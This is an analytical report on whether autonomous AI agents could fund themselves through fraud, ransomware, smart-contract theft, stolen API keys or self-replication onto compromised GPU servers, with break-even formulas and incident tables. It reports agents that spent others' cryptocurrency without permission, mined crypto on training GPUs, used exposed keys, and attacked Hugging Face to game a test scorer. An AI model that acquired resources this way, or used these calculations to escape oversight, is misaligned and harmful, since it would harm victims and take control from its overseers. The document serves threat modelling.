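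The FBI's figure of $32 million for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them, is far too low. It leaves out the losses of many victims, who either report no loss or go straight to a local FBI office. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year* (2026) counts payments on the blockchain and finds about $820 million for the same year.

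| Crime | Period | Cases | Total | Typical yield | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 2025 | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 (mean) | FBI |
| Business email fraud | 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 (mean) | FBI |
| Fake technical support | 2025 | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 (mean) | FBI |
| Extortion other than ransomware | 2025 | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 (mean) | FBI |
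| Ransomware | 2025 | – | $820 million | $59,556 (median) | Chainalysis |
| Cryptocurrency hacks | First half of 2026 | 207 | $972 million | $219,000 (median) | TRM Labs |

The FBI's average losses are total losses divided by the number of complaints. They don't measure what a criminal earns per attempt because they leave out people who ignored the message. A fraud that yields $123,000 once in 100,000 attempts brings in an average of $1.23 per attempt, so even a small inference cost per message could exceed the income.

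The mean losses also include many small payments. Asia Times reports Chainalysis's estimate that the average payment to a cryptocurrency scam was $2,764 in 2025, up from $782 the year before. A victim can make many payments before noticing the fraud, so losses per person can be much larger.

Ransomware is the only crime in the table with a rough success rate. Chainalysis estimates that 28% of ransom demands led to payment in 2025, possibly the lowest share on record. This figure excludes attacks that failed before the criminals could demand anything. The number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50%, while total payments fell by 8%, even though the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556.

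In a 2026 survey by the security company Sophos, the median payment was much higher, at $769,000, and 48% of organisations paid after criminals encrypted their data. The two sources probably cover different victims. Chainalysis counts payments it can trace to known gangs, and gangs increasingly target small and medium-sized businesses. An agent starting out would have more reason to expect the lower figure, since large organisations are harder to break into.

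Criminals can also buy access to a network that somebody else has already broken into. The average price fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ that Chainalysis quotes, though access with full control of a large company's network still costs much more. At these average prices, access is unlikely to limit ransomware income. A model that breaks in more cheaply would remove only a small part of a gang's costs, and the gang would still have to get the victim to pay.

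### How much AI has stolen so far

AI has helped people steal large sums, but there is little evidence of an agent stealing much on its own. Complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI involved losses of $893 million in 2025, or 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of this. The FBI describes criminals using AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations and to fake endorsements by celebrities. Victims often can't tell whether they were dealing with AI, so the true figure is probably higher. But the figure covers all losses in crimes where people used AI, including money they might have stolen without it.

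A comparison by Chainalysis has a similar weakness. Scam operations whose wallets were linked to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million, compared with $719,000 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. AI may have made those operations more productive, or successful operations may have had more money to spend on AI tools.

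A language model could take over the conversations in a fraud more readily than any other part. The FBI reports that criminal groups in Southeast Asia use victims of human trafficking as forced labour to run cryptocurrency investment scams. An agent would need inference instead of workers to hold these conversations, and could hold many at once. It would still need fake trading sites, ways to reach victims and somewhere to receive the money, and providers could shut down any of these.

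In April 2026, in the largest thefts with a suspected AI role, attackers widely believed to work for North Korea took almost $600 million from two cryptocurrency platforms. According to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026), TRM Labs thinks they used AI to choose targets and design the attacks. It bases this at least partly on how sophisticated the thefts were, which is indirect evidence. TRM Labs also thinks a state directed the thefts, so AI would have been a tool used by an experienced organisation.

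In November, The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reported a warning from CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, that attackers had used AI to help them abuse companies' ordinary business procedures and trigger unauthorised payments.

When models have acted without a criminal's instructions, little or no real money has been involved. An OpenAI research model spent someone else's cryptocurrency without permission to put a smart contract on a blockchain, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026). The currency came from a test network, where coins have no market value. The false invoices that the Qwen agent sent in Bottleneck Labs' test brought in nothing. Nobody had told either model to take money improperly, so both cases are evidence of a propensity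 to do so, but neither gives a realistic estimate of how much an agent could make.

Some autonomous attackers target computing power instead of money. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that in December, Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an agent seeking credentials for its Amazon cloud account.

### From takings to spendable money

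A thief can lose much of the money after a successful theft. When victims quickly report a fraudulent bank transfer, the FBI can ask the banks involved to freeze it. It did so in 3,900 cases in 2025. Criminals had tried to take $1.16 billion in those cases, and the banks froze $679 million (58%) of it. The FBI reports that banks froze $507 million of the $833 million (61%) in transfers within the United States, which implies a rate of about 52% for international transfers.

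These rates apply only to cases that the FBI took up, which are probably those with the best chance of recovery. The frozen money equals about 3% of all losses victims reported that year. Banks and exchanges also stop payments without the FBI's help, so thieves must lose more than 3% overall, but the data don't show how much more.

The discovery of one theft can cause others to fail. In March 2025, the FBI had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a fraud victim in Missouri. A month later, a separate fraud led a city government in Oregon to send more than $6 million to the same account. The bank, which already knew about the account, raised the alarm, and the city's bank recalled the money.

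Bank fraud suits an AI agent badly because the agent can't open its own account. Only 3% of business email fraud losses involved cryptocurrency, and most of the money moves through accounts that belong to people or companies. An agent would have to rely on an account holder, who might demand a share or go to the police. By contrast, 84% of investment scam losses involved cryptocurrency.

No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment, but the blockchain keeps a permanent public record of where the money went. Tracing companies label the wallets that thieves use, and exchanges can freeze money traced to those wallets when it arrives. TRM Labs runs a network of more than 70 exchanges and other firms that share these labels, and it says this has cut response times from days to minutes. A cloud provider that accepts cryptocurrency could check the same labels before selling computing power to an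 agent. An agent could therefore hold stolen money for a long time and get little use from it.

None of the sources reliably estimates how much of the stolen money a thief could spend for any of these crimes. We can only test how much an estimate depends on that share. If a thief could spend half, GPT-5's search of the 2,849 contracts would have lost about $1,630. A theft of TRM Labs' median size would still leave about $110,000, enough to pay for two months of the server that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro. Freezing and fees on that scale would wipe out the gains from small thefts found by expensive searches, but not from a single large theft.

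### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can run the same models before a thief does, usually at lower cost. Finding each flaw with GPT-5 cost $1,738 because most of the contracts it searched were sound. A developer checking a single contract would pay $1.22 per attempt at the same prices, so even a hundred attempts would cost $122, less than a tenth as much. Xiao and colleagues designed their software so that developers could also test contracts before release, and OpenAI has committed $10 million in API credits to cyber defence.

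The developer's advantage is smaller than these prices suggest. Developers have to find and repair every serious flaw, while a thief needs to find only one, and the models in EVMbench were worse at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. Some developers also won't check. Xiao and colleagues found two flawed contracts, but got no reply from the developer of one and had no way to contact the developer of the other.

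Some evidence suggests that defences have improved where the most money is at stake. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) reports that losses from attacks on decentralised finance, the trading and lending services that run on smart contracts, had fallen 74% from their peak in 2022, although attacks had become more frequent. Those figures, from the security company Immunefi, predate October's record losses. Checking code also doesn't protect a firm whose staff or secret keys are the weak point. If defenders continue to audit the contracts that hold the most money first, an agent that relies on flaws in code will mostly find them in neglected contracts that hold little.

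## Stealing computing power instead of buying it

An agent that steals money still has to find a provider willing to take it, but one that steals computing power can use it at once. It needs no wallet, bank or exchange, so it loses nothing to fees or frozen accounts. However, it can't save computing power for later as it could save money, and it loses access when the owner notices.

What an agent can do with stolen capacity depends on what it has taken:

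- A stolen API key gives access to a provider's models at the key owner's expense. These may include the best closed models, but the agent can't run its own weights this way, and the provider can cancel the key.
- A hijacked cloud account lets the agent order whatever the account holder could, which may include both hosted models and rented GPUs.
- A compromised machine is somebody else's computer under the agent's control. If its GPUs have enough memory, the agent can run any weights it holds, and no model provider sees the requests.

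An agent that calls a model through an API could keep running with only stolen keys, but a model that has copied its own weights needs a hijacked account or a compromised machine to run on.

### The METR theft

In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR and used it for three weeks. One of METR's researchers had been running agents on a personal cloud server, which a software flaw left open to the internet for several days (METR, 2026). The attackers used credit that would have cost about $600,000, but METR lost no money because the model's developer had provided the credit for free. METR describes the attackers as outsiders, not agents from its own tests.

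The table converts $600,000 into work at prices from earlier sections.

| Use | Price | Number for $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 100-step agent run with GPT-6 Astra | $38.23 | 15,700 |
| The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | 7,100 |
| Freelance project at Claude Fable 5's spending cap | $150 | 4,000 |
| Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | 3,600 |
| Three days of running a business in Bottleneck Labs' test | $400 | 1,500 |
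| One month's rent of a server for Kimi K3.1 Pro | $54,000 | 11 |

The thieves could not have bought everything in the table. The key worked only for public models, and GPT-6.2 Astra did not exist in March. AISI also ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards off, which an ordinary key doesn't allow. But the sum is very large for an autonomous actor. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' test had combined sales of $826.

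METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed for so long. Its staff were used to heavy token use and frequent error messages from providers. The credit was free, so METR received no bill, and it could not set a spending limit on the key. The thieves' average of about $29,000 a day was also within the range of METR's own usage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that its three investigators used about $400,000 of API credit in six days, or $67,000 a day.

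In May, hackers attacked METR again. METR had received a tip that they seemed to want money and might be looking for access to frontier models. The hackers relied heavily on AI agents to search for weaknesses, but METR found no sign that they obtained any private data.

### Other victims and the resale trade

Thieves have run up large bills much faster at smaller organisations. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that a development company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February, somebody used its stolen Google Cloud key to run up $82,314 in about two days. MSSP Alert describes an earlier case from the security company Sysdig, where the victim owed $30,000 after three hours. These cases became public partly because the bills were so large, and the typical theft is probably smaller.

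Sysdig coined "LLMjacking" for this crime in May 2024 and estimated that it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the figure to over $100,000 four months later. Sysdig modelled both figures as worst cases, but the Mexican company's loss of about $41,000 a day shows that the lower one was realistic.

Attackers had also begun to use stolen cloud credentials to switch on models that the account holder had never enabled. In principle, an escaped model could use the same credentials to rent GPUs and run its own weights on them. This would be much harder than using models that a provider already hosts, as the thieves in the cases above did. It would also require finding an available server, which is difficult even for paying customers.

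Many thieves sell the access instead of using it. According to Sysdig, the buyers include people banned by a provider and organisations in sanctioned countries. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a black market that was handling billions of stolen tokens by 2025. That volume is fairly small. A billion tokens cost about $850 at the price of an Opus 4.6 run on The Last Ones, and the METR thieves could have used roughly 700 billion.

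The number of attempts is easier to measure than the amount stolen. Techzine reports that researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions against AI services between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Pillar Security linked them to an organised operation that found unprotected services, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Decoys hold nothing worth stealing, so these figures don't measure how much free AI access attackers obtain.

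A human who steals tokens has to find buyers, and most will expect a discount on the provider's price. An AI agent can use the tokens itself, so they are worth the full price to it as long as it has enough useful work to do. If it sold them, it would have to collect and spend the proceeds like any other stolen money.

### Copying a model onto other people's machines

Air and colleagues tested the remaining route, compromised machines, in more than 1,000 experiments. An agent started on one server and had to break into another, which had one deliberately planted flaw, and install a complete AI system there. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the new copy answered requests. The rates below exclude attempts in which the model refused to take part.

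| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 58% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | – | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% |

Refusals greatly reduce some models' success rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on this task, so it left a working copy in only 7% of all attempts. Opus 4.6 refused 10% of the time and succeeded in 72% of all attempts. Refusals offer limited protection because they were inconsistent and anyone who holds a model's weights can train them away.

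Leaving a working copy was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took control of the target as often as Opus 4.6 did, but left a working copy only 6% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement over the next nine months came from better handling of the large files and software that a model needs. Developers have good reason to keep improving this skill because it is part of ordinary technical work.

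In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself three times in a row across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine, which had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. One successful chain doesn't show how often such chains succeed. In laboratory tests of Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three steps.

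The targets were much easier to attack than most real servers. They had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and they stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack and made sure that the machine had suitable GPUs. Few servers on the open internet have such GPUs, and Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild.

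A simple calculation shows how much depends on that obstacle. Suppose each copy finds *n* suitable servers a day, takes over each one with probability *s*, and survives for *L* days before the owner removes it. Over its lifetime it produces on average

*R* = *nsL*

new copies, and the population grows only if *R* is above 1. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. With that lifetime and a 33% success rate, each copy has to find one suitable server about every three days. If owners respond within a day, it has to find three a day. If defences cut the success rate to 1%, it has to find ten a day even with a lifetime of ten days. The ten-day figure covers intrusions of all kinds, and an owner may notice sooner when expensive chips are suddenly busy.

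### How far agents got at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of what agents can gain access to, because the target was a real company. According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of machines managed together, and started a program with broad privileges on another. They went from running code on a single worker to controlling parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours. With that access, they could probably have used some of Hugging Face's computing power for other purposes.

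METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI was testing them on security tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents apparently did not want computing power. They wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

The agents had no need to steal computing power, because OpenAI ran their inference on its own machines throughout. Activity dropped sharply after many of the runs ended on 12 July. An independent actor would have to pay for hundreds of agents working in parallel for days. The attack therefore shows what a very well-funded group of agents can do, but not what a small actor could afford. The agents also ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and the model that did most of the work was never meant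 for release.

An agent did break into one container (an isolated space for running software) that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting to run a security application. The agents used the container to relay requests and run code, but they did not need it to run a model.

Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, 11 days after the agents first reached the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had investigated an alert on 27 June about related activity and decided the test could continue. Even a leading AI developer can therefore take weeks to recognise that its own computers are being misused.

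### Agents that took computing power without permission

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the clearest documented case, which occurred during the training of an agent called ROME on Alibaba Cloud. The cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but then matched the alerts to episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted GPUs from training to mine cryptocurrency, although it had not been prompted to do this and its tasks did not require it.

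Mining turns computing power into money, which is the reverse of what an agent does when it buys tokens. ROME misused chips that the team had already given it and did not break into anyone else's. *Let It Flow* treats the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning with tools. The case is good evidence that an agent can take resources without being told to, but much weaker evidence that it would do so to keep itself running.

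*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents apparently built by OpenAI searched the web for exposed API keys and used them to get data for their tasks from an FBI crime-statistics site. Using someone else's key to a model provider in the same way would amount to stealing inference.

A developer's own data centre may be the easiest place for a leading closed model to take computing power, because its weights are already there on suitable chips. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. Wiblin discussed the study on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in May and gave more computing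 power as an example of what such agents might want. He added that the models were still too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage. He said this before OpenAI's agents took control of a cluster in the company's own cloud in July.

None of these agents is known to have taken computing power to survive. Air and colleagues also cite AISI's finding that models never spontaneously tried to replicate in its evaluations, even though their measured ability to do so rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

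### What stolen machines are worth

Many computers already let anyone who finds them use AI for free. Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models, does not require a password by default, and Clark cites a count of about 175,000 publicly reachable servers running it. In June 2026, Sysdig watched somebody use one of these servers to run an automated hacking tool that was still in development. The tool requested four open-weight models, three with 4 to 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion.

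If those requests are typical, most exposed servers are far too small to run a leading model. An 8-billion-parameter model can fit in 4 GB, about 1/400 of what Kimi K3.1 Pro needs. Splitting a large model across many small machines would be even harder than splitting it across two servers, so small machines are better suited to running separate copies of a small model.

Using a stranger's machine also exposes the agent's plans. The hacking tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig reconstructed the tool's entire design. An agent that runs on stolen hardware similarly risks revealing its notes, passwords and wallet keys to the hardware's owner.

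Whether theft is cheaper than renting depends on how often it works and how long it lasts. If an attempt costs *c* dollars in inference and succeeds with probability *s*, and the machine then stays usable for *L* hours, theft is cheaper than a rent of *P* dollars an hour when

*c* / (*sL*) < *P*.

Nobody has published a value of *c* for real GPU servers, so the table uses an illustrative $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. The rents are the November medians. The two lifetimes are roughly the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems and the median detection time that Air and colleagues cite.

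| Hardware | Rent saved in 2 days | Success rate needed | Rent saved in 10 days | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 | $93 | Never pays | $466 | 36% |
| Two H100s | $376 | 45% | $1,882 | 9% |
| Eight B300s | $3,579 | 5% | $17,894 | 1% |

On these figures, stealing a single older chip is hardly worth the effort, while stealing a server that can run the best open-weight model is worth it even if 19 attempts in 20 fail. But such servers are scarce, and an owner who could rent one out for $54,000 a month has a strong reason to watch it. The actor would also have to find a new server and load the weights again each time an owner noticed the theft.

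An actor that only wants work done would usually gain more from a stolen API key. The METR key gave the thieves about $29,000 worth of inference a day, 16 times the daily rent of the B300 server. They also didn't have to copy weights or find GPUs. Even an escaped model with its own hardware could use a stolen key for routine work.

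## When spending on inference pays for itself

An actor that pays for its own inference has to decide which tasks to attempt and how much to spend on each before giving up, while one that uses a stolen API key has little reason to save tokens.

### The best budget for one attempt

Suppose an attempt with a budget of *b* dollars succeeds with probability *p*(*b*). A success pays *V* dollars, of which the actor can spend a share *u*. Other costs, such as tools, fees and adverts, come to *F* per attempt. The expected profit is

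*uVp*(*b*) − *b* − *F*.

Raising the budget is worthwhile as long as one more dollar of inference brings in more than a dollar of usable income. On a logarithmic curve, where each doubling of the budget adds *k* to the success rate, the slope of *p*(*b*) is *k*/(*b* ln 2). The best budget is therefore where

*uVk* / (*b* ln 2) = 1, which gives *b*\* = *uVk* / ln 2.

This is a maximum because the slope keeps falling as the budget grows. *F* does not appear in the answer, so it does not change how long a single attempt should run, though it can make an attempt not worth starting.

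In the hypothetical example from AISI, *k* is 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If a success pays $200 and the actor can spend half of it, the best budget is 100 × 0.054 / 0.693, or about $7.80. The success rate at that budget is 28%, so an attempt brings in an average of $28 the actor can spend, which leaves about $20 after the inference budget and before subtracting *F*.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

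- Success follows a logarithmic curve through AISI's two hypothetical points, which lie at $0.40 and $10 if tokens cost $0.20 per million.
- Every attempt uses its whole budget.
- A failure costs nothing except tokens and *F*.
- The $200 payoff and the usable share of one half are illustrative.

Only the product *uV* matters, so halving the payoff has the same effect as halving the usable share.

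| Payoff | Usable share | Best budget | Success rate | Profit before *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50% | $7.79 | 28% | $20.34 |
| $100 | 50% | $3.90 | 23% | $7.47 |
| $200 | 10% | $1.56 | 16% | $1.56 |
| $200 | 5% | $0.78 | 10% | $0.24 |
| $200 | 2.5% | $0.39 | 5% | −$0.15 |

Profit falls faster than the payoff because the actor earns less from each success and can also justify spending less on each attempt. At the best budget, the profit before *F* is *uV*(*p* − *k*/ln 2), which is positive only if the success rate is above 7.8%. On this curve, no budget makes the attempt worthwhile unless the usable payoff is at least $7.35. When the usable payoff is above about $128, the formula gives a best budget of more than $10, where AISI's example ends.

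An agent that recognises success can stop early, so only its failed attempts use the whole budget. Raising the spending limit by a dollar then adds less than a dollar to average spending, so the best limit rises from $7.80 to about $11.

An actor with plenty of jobs and little cash should spend much less on each. Its return ratio is highest at $0.57 per attempt, where an average success costs $7.35. But that assumes *F* is zero. If each attempt also costs $5 in fees, the inference budget with the highest return on total spending rises to about $3, because spending more on inference makes it less likely that the fee is wasted.

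The return on extra tokens differs for other kinds of work. At AISI's token price and a usable payoff of $100, the larger budgets that McFadyen and colleagues tested would pay for themselves on FrontierMath but not on SWE-Bench Pro. Raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens on the mathematics problems would cost $1.80 and add $11.70 of expected income. Going from 16 to 30 million on the software tasks would cost $2.80 and add about 30 cents. An actor should also base its estimate on gains measured without an answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 when it was not.

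### Return ratios for theft and lawful work

The search of 2,849 smart contracts by Xiao and colleagues is the best measurement of a complete activity, because it includes the cost of checking sound contracts. GPT-5's takings were $3,694 against costs of $3,476, a return ratio of 1.06 if the thief could spend everything. Losing 10% of the takings would lower the ratio to 0.96 and leave the thief with a loss of about $150.

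Most other tests leave out the search for targets worth attacking. Checking one contract cost $1.22 and an average flaw was worth $1,847, so if the researchers had checked only the two flawed contracts, the ratio of value to cost would have been about 1,500. Only one contract in about 1,400 had a flaw that GPT-5 could find, so the actual ratio was 1.06. More generally, if an agent has a ratio of *R* on targets known to be worth attacking, and a share *s* of real targets are like them, its overall ratio is *R* × *s*, provided that worthless targets cost as much to check.

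*CyberChainBench* (2026) chooses flawed contracts and also directs the agent to the file or function involved in a past theft, tells it to scale up its capital to match the original incident, and counts only its best result. Takings in such a test measure how well an agent can exploit a known flaw rather than what a thief would earn by looking for one.

Bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws in their software, offer a lawful comparison. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 25 real systems with 40 flaws that had already earned bounties. The agents had up to three attempts per task to find a flaw without being told what it was.

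| Agent | Flaws found | Bounties | Inference | Return ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $70 | 34 |
| Codex with o3 | 5 | $3,720 | $123 | 30 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 1 | $1,080 | $66 | 16 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | $185 | 7 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 2 | $1,025 | $203 | 5 |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | $115 | 1.1 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0 | $0 | $44 | 0 |
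| Custom agent with o3 | 0 | $0 | $368 | 0 |
| All eight | 13 | $9,700 | $1,174 | 8 |

Newer models would probably find more flaws than these older ones. But every system tested contained at least one flaw worth paying for. If only one real system in 30 did, Codex with o3 would barely cover the cost of its inference, even if the company accepted every report and the agent could spend the whole bounty. The table also leaves out the work of setting up the systems, which took the researchers up to tens of hours per system, and the messages that a company and a bounty hunter may exchange for weeks or months before payment.

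Estimates for crime against companies have to assume a success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a ransomware group of ten people who make 200 attacks a year. It assumes that 6.4% of them succeed and that each success brings in $165,000, or $10,560 per attack on average. About 20% goes to the operator who supplies the ransomware, which leaves the group $8,448 per attack.

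If an AI agent succeeds as often as these people do, and an attack costs $168 in inference (the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's undefended Zero Energy network), the return ratio is 50. It drops to 5 if 28% of successful attacks lead to payment and the payment is $59,556, which are Chainalysis's estimates for 2025. The first ratio falls below 1 if fewer than 0.13% of attacks succeed, and the second if fewer than 1.3% do.

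Neither ratio accounts for frozen or seized money. The $168 figure is also probably too low for a whole attack. Each person in the modelled group handles 20 attacks a year, or about one every two and a half weeks, and an agent would have to do all of that work, including any negotiation with the victim.

The table lists these results alongside those from earlier sections. It assumes the actor can spend all its income except the ransomware operator's share and the 10% loss.

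| Activity | Income | Inference | Return ratio | What the ratio assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-contract search | $3,694 | $3,476 | 1.06 | No rival gets there first |
| The same, with 10% lost | $3,325 | $3,476 | 0.96 | As above |
| Bug bounties, eight agents | $9,700 | $1,174 | 8 | Every system has a flaw that earns a bounty |
| Freelance projects, Claude Fable 5 | $95 per attempt | Up to $150 | At least 0.6 | Average fees, and clients already found |
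| Simulated vending, GPT-6 Astra | $15,015 | $3,000–5,000 | 3–5 | Simulated customers, and no charge for input tokens |
| Real businesses, Bottleneck Labs | $0 | $2,800 | 0 | Nothing beyond the test itself |
| Ransomware, higher estimate | $8,448 per attack | $168 | 50 | 6.4% success, $165,000 per success |
| Ransomware, lower estimate | $854 per attack | $168 | 5 | 6.4% success, 28% of victims pay $59,556 |

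The high ratios all depend on something the actor would have to supply itself, such as a target with a known flaw, a customer or an assumed success rate. When agents had to find their own targets or customers, the ratio was close to 1 or zero.

### Why growth stops

At a return ratio of 1.06, an actor that reinvested everything would double its money in about 12 rounds. The smart-contract search could not continue for that many rounds, because one round used up six months of new contracts on its blockchain. If new contracts kept appearing at the same rate and the same share had flaws, searching all of them would bring in about $600 a month before costs, less than half the monthly rent of one A100 chip.

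An actor that can tell which targets are promising will attack those first, so its next dollar earns less than its average dollar. It should stop when the next dollar brings in only a dollar, even if its average revenue per dollar spent is still well above $1.

Rivals speed up this decline. If the white-hat hacker had rescued the $2,500 from the larger flaw before GPT-5's search, the ratio would have been 0.34. Such competition is growing. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that hackers are turning into "AI agent babysitters" while their models attack websites autonomously.

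In lawful work, a buyer may stop buying when there are too many sellers. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting most reports to its open-source bounty programme (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The company blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, and plans to redesign the programme in 2027. The programme paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. If a report costs $1 to produce, even a $100 reward covers the cost of 100 reports, so the sender breaks even when only one is valid, but Google has to read the other 99. Google's other bounty programmes remain open.

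Defenders affect both an attacker's chance of success and how much that chance rises with extra spending. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an attacker and a defender both invest in AI. The attacker pays a fixed cost to adopt AI, and each further unit of spending wears down the defences less than the one before. But when the defender invests more, there is more to wear down, so the attacker gets a higher return on additional spending.

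Better defences could therefore make an attacker spend more while earning less. Suppose they cut the success rate in the worked example from 28% to 10% at a budget of $7.79, but raise the gain from each doubling of the budget from 5.4 to 8 percentage points. The most profitable budget rises to about $11.50, and the expected profit falls from $20 to $3. These figures are invented, and the model does not establish how large the effect is in practice.

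### One task and a large operation

An actor with a good average return can still go broke if its income varies too much. In the bounty test, the agents running on Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each found one flaw, but one flaw was worth $1,080 and the other $125. The largest bounty in the benchmark was $30,485, more than twice what the best agent could have earned by repairing 36 of the 40 flaws.

An actor with limited funds also needs enough money to keep trying after repeated failures. If attempts are independent and success is rare, a 95% chance of at least one success requires a reserve of about three times the average cost per success. The table lists the cost of one attempt, this reserve, and the budget of a larger operation separately.

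| Activity | One attempt | Reserve for a 95% chance of a success | Larger operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 28% success | $7.79 | $78 | $7,790 for 1,000 jobs |
| Smart-contract search | $1.22 | $5,200 | $35,000 for ten blockchains of the same size |
| Ransomware, 6.4% success | $168 | $7,700 | $34,000 for 200 attacks |
| Ransomware, 1% success | $168 | $50,000 | $34,000 for 200 attacks, with a 13% chance that all fail |

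The reserves cover only inference, and they are too small if attempts tend to fail together. The reserve for smart contracts would pay for about 4,300 checks, more than the number of suitable contracts on the blockchain that Xiao and colleagues searched.

An actor has to commit more money to run its own hardware than to use an API, where it can pay for one job at a time. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same success curve as the worked example, the actor would need about 1,900 jobs a month to cover the server's $54,000 rent.

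At the other extreme, the estimates for one attack don't scale to a very large operation, because the ransom market is limited. An actor that made 200 ransomware attacks a day, or 73,000 a year, would spend about $12 million a year on inference at $168 per attack. With a 6.4% success rate and $165,000 per success, it would collect $771 million a year. All ransomware victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024, according to the Chainalysis figure that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses as a check. The operation would have to displace nearly every other gang or almost double the world total, and either would draw a strong response.

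### How cheaper inference turns losses into profits

Over time, saturation lowers the return ratio and falling inference prices raise it. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, the rate Roodman and Bye estimated for Epoch AI, the best budget in dollars stays the same on a logarithmic curve. That budget then buys 13 times as many tokens, or 3.7 more doublings, which adds 20 percentage points to the success rate in the worked example.

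If a job pays $10 and the actor can spend $5 of it, the formula today gives a budget of 39 cents and a success rate of 5%, so the actor loses an average of 15 cents per attempt. A year later, the same budget buys 25 million tokens, the success rate is 25%, and the actor makes an average of 85 cents per attempt. The smallest usable payoff worth pursuing drops from $7.35 to 57 cents.

The original $200 job gains proportionally less. Its $7.79 budget would buy about 500 million tokens, ten times the limit of AISI's example, and the curve may well have flattened by that point. If the actor stops at 50 million tokens, the attempt costs $0.77 instead of $10, and the profit rises from $20 at today's best budget to about $29.

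The change is larger in the smart-contract search, assuming that a thief can spend half the takings and that the same flaws are still there a year later.

| | At GPT-5's cost | One year later at Epoch's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Usable takings | $1,847 | $1,847 |
| Inference | $3,476 | $267 |
| Profit | −$1,629 | $1,580 |
| Return ratio | 0.53 | 6.9 |

If rivals had left only about a seventh of the money, the second search would still break even. Xiao and colleagues point out that a thief could use cheap checks to skip contracts unlikely to have flaws. If such a check ruled out half the contracts without missing a flaw, the ratio would double again.

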